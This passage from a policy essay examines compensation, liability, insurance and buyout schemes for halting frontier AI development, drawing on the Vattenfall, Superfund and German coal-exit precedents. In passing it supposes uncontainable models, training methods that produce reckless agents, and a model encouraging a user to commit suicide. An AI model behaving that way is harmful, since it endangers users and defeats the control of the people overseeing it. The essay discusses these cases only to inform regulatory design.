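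Critics thought Germany had paid too much. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that investors usually inflate treaty claims, and that Vattenfall could not have expected much more even if it had won. In its report, the BMU denies that the arbitration affected the amount. The contract partly supports the ministry, because RWE, a German company with no treaty claim, got the same price for its lost electricity. But the arbitration may have raised the price for both companies, and it had already cost Germany €25.5 million in legal expenses.

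The companies' compensation depended much more on what the state had promised than on how much they lost. E.ON sought over €8 billion and received €42.5 million, about 0.5% of that. A developer could expect similar treatment from a German court. It would have a poor claim for the profits of a model that nobody had approved, but a good claim for money it had spent because a recent law encouraged the investment. The amount would be harder to work out because a half-trained model, unlike electricity, has no market price.

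### What foreign investors could claim

Investors in AI companies cannot use the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers only energy, but many countries have signed broader investment treaties. These often let a shareholder claim for its own loss, whereas under most national laws only the company can sue for harm to the company. An investor could make the same allegations as Vattenfall, which accused Germany of expropriation, unfair treatment, discrimination, breaking its commitments and failing to protect the investment. Nobody appears to have brought such a claim over an AI model yet.

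Few of the large investors could take the United States to arbitration. SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI, but no treaty gives Japanese investors that right against the US government. US trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore do allow such claims. SK Telecom, a South Korean company that invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, could consider one if an order to stop development destroyed the value of its stake.

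An investor's claim for compensation would probably fail if the order was a genuine safety measure. Under the Korean agreement, a nondiscriminatory rule that protects public safety is not an indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. The government can also invoke the agreement's essential security exception, which a tribunal must then accept. The investor's best argument would be that officials singled out one developer and ignored equally dangerous models elsewhere, but the security exception could defeat that claim too.

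In Europe, much depends on the investor's home country. After a 2018 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Germany argued that EU law forbids arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another. GroJIL's *Vattenfall Dispute Settled* (2021) points out that the Vattenfall settlement left this question unresolved. Six months after the settlement, the Court of Justice accepted Germany's argument in another case, so a Swedish investor in a German AI company would now struggle to enforce an award inside the EU.

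American investors do not have that problem, and the United States has investment treaties with several EU members, including Poland, though not with Germany or France. But a recall under the AI Act would come from the European Commission, and those treaties bind only the member states. So an investor would have to bring a claim against Poland for carrying out the recall. It would also need an investment in Poland, such as a data center. Selling subscriptions to Polish customers from California might not be enough.

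## Who should pay: firms, investors or the public?

Courts in the United States and Germany would mostly leave a halted developer with its own losses, but a legislature could decide otherwise. It would have to distinguish the cost of harm, such as repairs and medical care after a model goes wrong, from the cost of the halt itself, such as a wasted training run, rent on idle chips and wages for workers without a project. Most proposals for making AI companies pay cover only harm, so they would not apply when a halt prevents the harm and the only cost is that of halting.

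### Four ideas about fairness

Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a line of development, and the government then stops the work because it has found that nobody can reliably contain the models.

Environmental lawyers would start from the principle that the polluter pays. The developer chose the line of development, knew most about it and could have tested it sooner, so it should absorb the $10 billion and pay for any clean-up. This is less fair when every developer uses the faulty method, because the one that regulators happen to examine first pays for a risk that the whole industry created.

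Another principle assigns the loss to those who would have profited, including shareholders, lenders and chip suppliers. The lenders and suppliers accepted the risk in return for interest or sales. Kaplow (2003) says in *Transition Policy* that arguments for compensating the losers from a new law usually apply in reverse to its winners. If a halt shifts $2 billion of sales to the halted company's rivals, a tax on their windfall could cover part of the cost. But Kaplow warns that such taxes can discourage useful investment. A rival may have gained customers because it had spent years on a safer method, and a government that wants safer methods shouldn't tax away the reward for developing them.

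A third possibility is that the people a halt protects should pay for it, as taxpayers pay for flood defenses. But most of the people an American halt would protect live abroad, where Congress can't tax them. Paying a company not to endanger you also seems odd. Efficiency alone can't settle who should pay. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, observe that anyone can redescribe a harm as a benefit withheld, so the answer depends on who had the right to begin with. They discuss a test by the economist William Fischel, under which the state pays owners when it demands more than normal good behavior, such as keeping land open as a park, but pays nothing when it stops them emitting hazardous waste. Under that test, the state would pay a developer it required to lend idle chips to government researchers, but not one it stopped from developing an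 uncontainable model.

Finally, no one should have to bear a public burden alone. The US Supreme Court described this as a purpose of the Takings Clause in 1960, and French law has sometimes applied the principle more generously. In 1934 France banned cream substitutes to help dairy farmers, and the company La Fleurette had to give up a product that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Four years later France's highest administrative court ordered the state to compensate it. A developer would have a similar complaint if regulators stopped its work but let rivals continue using the same training method.

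A developer whose carelessness made the line of development dangerous has a weak claim to compensation under most of these principles. False alarms are harder to judge, because the company may have done nothing wrong and still have lost $10 billion for the sake of other people's safety.

### Why a full refund backfires

Economists tend to ask how investors will behave if they expect compensation. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) studies owners who build on land that the government may later take. If what they build doesn't affect the government's decision, zero compensation is efficient. Full compensation is inefficient because an owner who is sure of it builds as if the government would never need the land, and the building is wasted if the government takes it.

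Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended this reasoning to legal changes in general. Investors already bear the risk that customers lose interest or that a rival invents something better. He argued that a change in government policy is a similar risk, and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does.

Take a line of AI development that costs $10 billion and returns $15 billion if the government allows it. There is a 40% chance that the government stops it, and then it returns nothing. Without compensation, its expected value is

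0.6 × $15 billion − $10 billion = −$1 billion

A sensible company wouldn't start. If the government promises to refund the outlay, the expected value to the company becomes

0.6 × $15 billion + 0.4 × $10 billion − $10 billion = +$3 billion

With a full refund, the company goes ahead. Taxpayers expect to lose $4 billion and the company expects to gain $3 billion, an expected net loss to society of $1 billion before counting any harm the line might do. Because the company can't lose its money, it would start even a line with a 95% chance of being stopped.

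| Share of the outlay refunded | Company's expected value at a 40% chance of a stop | Highest chance of a stop at which it would still break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1 billion | 33% |
| A quarter | $0 | 40% |
| Half | +$1 billion | 50% |
| All | +$3 billion | 100% |

Private insurance doesn't distort the decision in this way. An insurer facing a 40% chance of paying out $10 billion would charge at least $4 billion, and the line would still lose $1 billion on average. Kaplow points out that large companies with many shareholders have little need for such cover, since each shareholder can spread the risk across other investments. A developer that wanted it would probably need a special policy, because ordinary business-interruption insurance usually covers only closures that follow physical damage.

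### Why paying nothing can also go wrong

An AI developer can influence whether the government stops its work. Blume and colleagues found that when an owner's investment affects the government's decision, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. Miceli and Segerson explain that a government that weighs costs will hesitate to demolish an expensive building, so an owner who expects too little compensation will overbuild to make demolition less likely.

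A developer could protect itself from a halt by quickly getting its models into hospitals and government departments, so that stopping them would hurt many other people. Its investors would also resist a halt. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the money behind frontier developers as a bet on speed, part of which is already spent and can't be recovered.

The prospect of a total loss also gives a developer more reason not to look for faults or report them. Lawsuits have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, which a plaintiff can use to seek punitive damages.

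Economists use the term "fiscal illusion" for a government that counts only the costs in its own budget. Such a government may order too many halts if they cost the treasury nothing. Miceli and Segerson propose paying owners in full when the government's action was inefficient, meaning its costs exceeded its benefits, and nothing when it was efficient. This would give the government no reason to order an inefficient halt, and investors would not expect payment for an efficient one.

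This rule needs care when most alarms are false. In the earlier example, 99 of the regulator's 108 halts were mistakes, yet ordering all of them was still worthwhile. Compensating the 99 at $5 billion each would cost $495 billion, and fear of that bill would lead an agency to let dangerous lines of development continue. It would be better to base compensation on whether officials had good evidence when they acted. A developer would then be compensated for a reckless order, but not for a reasonable one that later proved unnecessary.

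Compensation can also win political support, because a company that expects to be paid has less reason to lobby against the law. Kaplow is skeptical of this argument, because payments can weaken opposition to bad laws as well as good ones, and influential groups get them most easily. Industries that expect protection later will also lobby harder for favors now.

### Smaller payments

Offering a partial refund as a compromise would probably do little to weaken a company's resistance. In the example, a refund of less than a quarter would leave the line unprofitable, but $2.5 billion is small next to the possible $15 billion the company would lose. Kaplow objects to partial public relief more generally, because investors will ignore whatever share of the loss the government covers and can insure the rest.

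The government could instead pay a fixed amount, based on what a prudent developer would have spent, so that spending more would bring no extra compensation. Miceli and Segerson show that this kind of payment can work for land, which exists whatever the compensation rule. It works less well for AI, because a fixed payment would still encourage some people to start lines of development that the government is likely to stop.

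#### Rewarding early disclosure

Suppose the company has spent its $10 billion and then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the regulator stops the line. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that someone else finds the fault in time to stop the line, and a 70% chance that the company earns its $15 billion. Saying nothing therefore earns the company $10.5 billion on average, so a reward for reporting would have to exceed that amount, which is more than the company has spent.

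If outside evaluators would find the fault 90% of the time, staying silent is worth only $1.5 billion to the developer, so a $2 billion reward is enough to make disclosure the better choice. Even if every halted developer received that reward, the original line would still have an expected value of −$0.2 billion, so nobody would start it just to collect the reward. This result depends mostly on inspection, without which the reward would be wasteful.

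Penalties would further reduce the necessary reward. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that harm someone and fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. After a catastrophe, directors could also be personally liable if their company had not employed independent evaluators. A reward scheme should exclude faults that a developer reports only after an incident or once an inquiry has begun.

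#### Paying only the workers

Paying workers costs far less than refunding investors. Six months' pay for 1,000 people who earn $400,000 a year comes to $200 million, or 2% of the outlay in the example. A payment that small would hardly make a bad investment attractive. Workers are also less able to spread the risk, because most have only one job, while an investor can own shares in a hundred companies.

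Paying workers who lose their jobs in a halt would make it easier for an employee to report a fault that might end their own project. Leading AI researchers would probably find new jobs quickly, so a cap on each payment could leave more money for data workers and for electricians on canceled construction projects. Shareholders would still have as much reason to fight the halt.

### How other industries set money aside

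A government can avoid some of these arguments by making companies provide money, insurance or a bond before they begin, an arrangement called financial assurance.

US regulators require nuclear plant owners to show that they can pay to dismantle their plants, usually by building up a trust fund during the plant's life. When Vermont Yankee closed in December 2014, after 42 years, its fund held about $665 million. Its owner, Entergy, put the cost of decommissioning at $1.24 billion. Federal rules allow 60 years for the job, so Entergy planned to leave the plant dormant while the fund grew. In 2019 it sold the site to a company that promised to finish sooner.

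A fund for retiring a frontier model would need to be full on the day of the model's release, since the model may earn most of its income within months and shutting down a dangerous model can't wait for investments to grow. The fund could pay for securing the weights, investigating the fault and moving customers to another model. Those costs are much smaller than the profits a developer might lose, which the fund could reasonably exclude.

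**Polluted sites.** The US Superfund law of 1980 can make companies pay to clean up waste they buried legally decades earlier, and one company may have to pay for the whole cleanup. By 1953 Hooker Chemical had buried more than 20,000 tons of chemical waste at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. President Carter declared an emergency there in 1978. In 1995 Occidental, which had bought Hooker, settled the federal claim for $129 million.

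A tax on oil and chemicals helped to pay for sites where no solvent company remained. Congress let the tax expire in 1995, and general taxpayers paid more of the cost until Congress revived the tax in 2021 and 2022.

Kaplow argues that charging companies for past conduct can be efficient if the hazard was there all along, because a company that expects such charges has a reason to look for hazards early. He would not charge them when an activity became harmful only because circumstances changed. A developer might fairly pay for a training method that had produced reckless agents from the beginning, but not for a chemistry model that became dangerous when someone else invented a cheap laboratory robot.

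Since 1977, federal law has required American coal companies to post a bond before they dig, so that the state can restore the land if they fail to. It also allows states to accept "self-bonds", which are backed only by the company's own finances. Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015 with $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Wyoming avoided the loss because the mines' next owner posted proper bonds.

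An AI developer's promise to finance its own shutdown would have the same defect, because the shutdown itself might bankrupt the developer. A bond from a third party, or cash in a separate account, would be safer. Anthropic, for example, owes $70.7 billion for computing over 12 months, so it would need about $17 billion to cover 90 days. If it set that much of its savings aside, a 90-day halt need not cause it to miss a payment, and its lenders would have less reason to oppose the halt. But a smaller developer might be unable to set aside 90 days of payments.

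Under its 2020 law on ending coal power, Germany negotiated compensation with the owners of plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. For most hard coal plants, it held auctions in which owners named the payment they would accept to close. The maximum payment fell in later rounds, and owners who waited too long faced closure without compensation.

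Germany's first auction to close coal plants retired 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. The winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and had cost about €3 billion, roughly ten times the total paid to all the winners. Owners accepted low prices because their plants had poor prospects and waiting would probably bring them less. Germany also set aside up to €4.8 billion for older coal workers who lost their jobs before they could retire.

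Under the coal law, owners knew roughly what to expect before they had to close. Germany's nuclear owners, by contrast, spent ten years in litigation before they settled.

### What people have proposed for AI

| Arrangement | Does it pay for harm? | Does it pay for a stop? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, until the developer runs out of money | No | Deters little once the possible harm exceeds the developer's wealth |
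| Shared liability | Yes, until the industry runs out of money | No, though rivals might choose to | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the policy limit | Only if the policy covers it | Insurers may refuse to offer it |
| Levy on computing | If the law says so | If the law says so | Charges safe and dangerous work alike |
| Public buyout | No | Yes | May encourage developers to start lines in order to sell them |

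#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. US law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI the same way.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for state legislatures, written by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. The developer of a "teacher" model might therefore have to pay for harm caused by a "student" model distilled from it. A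 developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would address this by letting a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide.

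Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, largely because a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it a reason, because a jury might decide that the safer release showed reasonable care and that the developer owes nothing. Ramakrishnan also fears that a developer facing ruinous claims would race harder, hoping to earn enough to survive. He concludes that no liability rule can replace regulation that applies before harm occurs.

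The Future of Life Institute bill exempts lenders, passive investors and suppliers of computing power. Congress created a similar exemption for lenders in 1996, after a court ruling made banks fear they might have to pay for their borrowers' pollution. The bill's exemption keeps credit available, but investors can lose only what they put in, and the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance for costs beyond that.

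One of its clauses could even make insurance harder to get. It cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the act. The drafters were evidently thinking of contracts that push liability onto small customers, but a liability insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify. A court would probably not read the clause to cancel insurance, since that would be self-defeating, but an explicit exception for insurers would remove the doubt.

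#### Liability shared by the industry

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the rest of the industry should pay when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can afford. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Victims would have more money to draw on, and every developer would have a reason to watch the others.

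US nuclear reactor owners already share liability. Each reactor site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident caused more damage than that, the owners of all US reactors would contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law caps liability at the insurance available, although an accident could do more damage than that.

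Sharing the bill could make each developer more careless. Friedman would limit this by charging rivals only after the responsible company had spent all its own money. He allows exceptions because a failed developer's staff and models could go to a less careful owner. In those cases, the rivals' payments could be loans to the developer.

Friedman designed the scheme to pay for harm, but it could also help finance a stop. The developer in the earlier example had only $50 billion to lose, so it preferred a 5% chance of causing a disaster, an expected loss of $2.5 billion, to a stop that would cost it $5 billion. If its rivals were liable for the next $150 billion, their expected loss would be $7.5 billion. Both sides would then be better off if the rivals paid the developer between $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion to stop.

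Competition law exists to prevent deals such as paying a competitor not to release a product. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements. The exemption would have to be narrow, because otherwise a company could threaten to do something reckless to get paid for abandoning it.

#### Compulsory insurance

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, wants governments to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. He hopes the leading developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It could inspect their safety work, charge riskier developers more and refuse to cover those that ignored its rules. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because that would be much like a self-bond. Trout works for a company that specializes in AI insurance, though it did not fund the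 article.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Covering the largest risks may require a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government backing, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

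If developers must carry insurance, an insurer could force a halt by withdrawing its cover, and the developer would have no compensation and perhaps no appeal. If no insurer offered cover, the requirement would become a ban that the legislature never voted for. The law should therefore specify what happens in that case, for example by letting a regulator decide whether work can continue if the developer puts down a large cash deposit.

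#### A levy on computing

A government could charge developers for the computing power they buy and put the money into a fund. A 1% levy on Anthropic's payments for computing would raise about $700 million over 12 months. The fund could support workers and pay for investigations during a halt, and it would still exist if the developer went bankrupt. Because the charge is collected in advance, developers would also pay for the risk of disasters so large that nobody would be left to sue them.

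The levy's simplicity is also its main fault, because firms would pay the same levy on an hour of safety testing as on an hour of training an unsafe agent. Discounts for independently checked safeguards would help. The lapse of the Superfund tax shows that a legislature may stop collecting the money long before the danger ends.

#### Public buyouts

In a buyout, the government would pay a developer to end a model line and hand over the weights for secure storage. It could copy Germany's coal-closure auctions by lowering its maximum price every few months and then ordering developers to end any remaining lines without payment. Developers would have a reason to come forward early, and the government would learn what price they would accept.

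In a government buyout, the developers most eager to sell would be those with the least to lose. A company might sell a model that it was about to retire anyway, then use the money to train a replacement by the same method. The contract would therefore have to cover the whole line of models and forbid the company to rebuild it. Only lines that exist when the government announces the scheme should be eligible, or developers will start new ones to sell. Even then, investors might expect a second buyout after the first.

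Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, observe that scholars have debated at length when to give relief from a change in the law but have said little about who should decide. An AI safety agency that paid compensation from its own budget would hesitate to order a halt. A legislature that set the payment after each halt would probably favor the companies with the best lobbyists. A separate tribunal would be less exposed to both pressures, especially if it followed rules written before anyone knew which company would claim.
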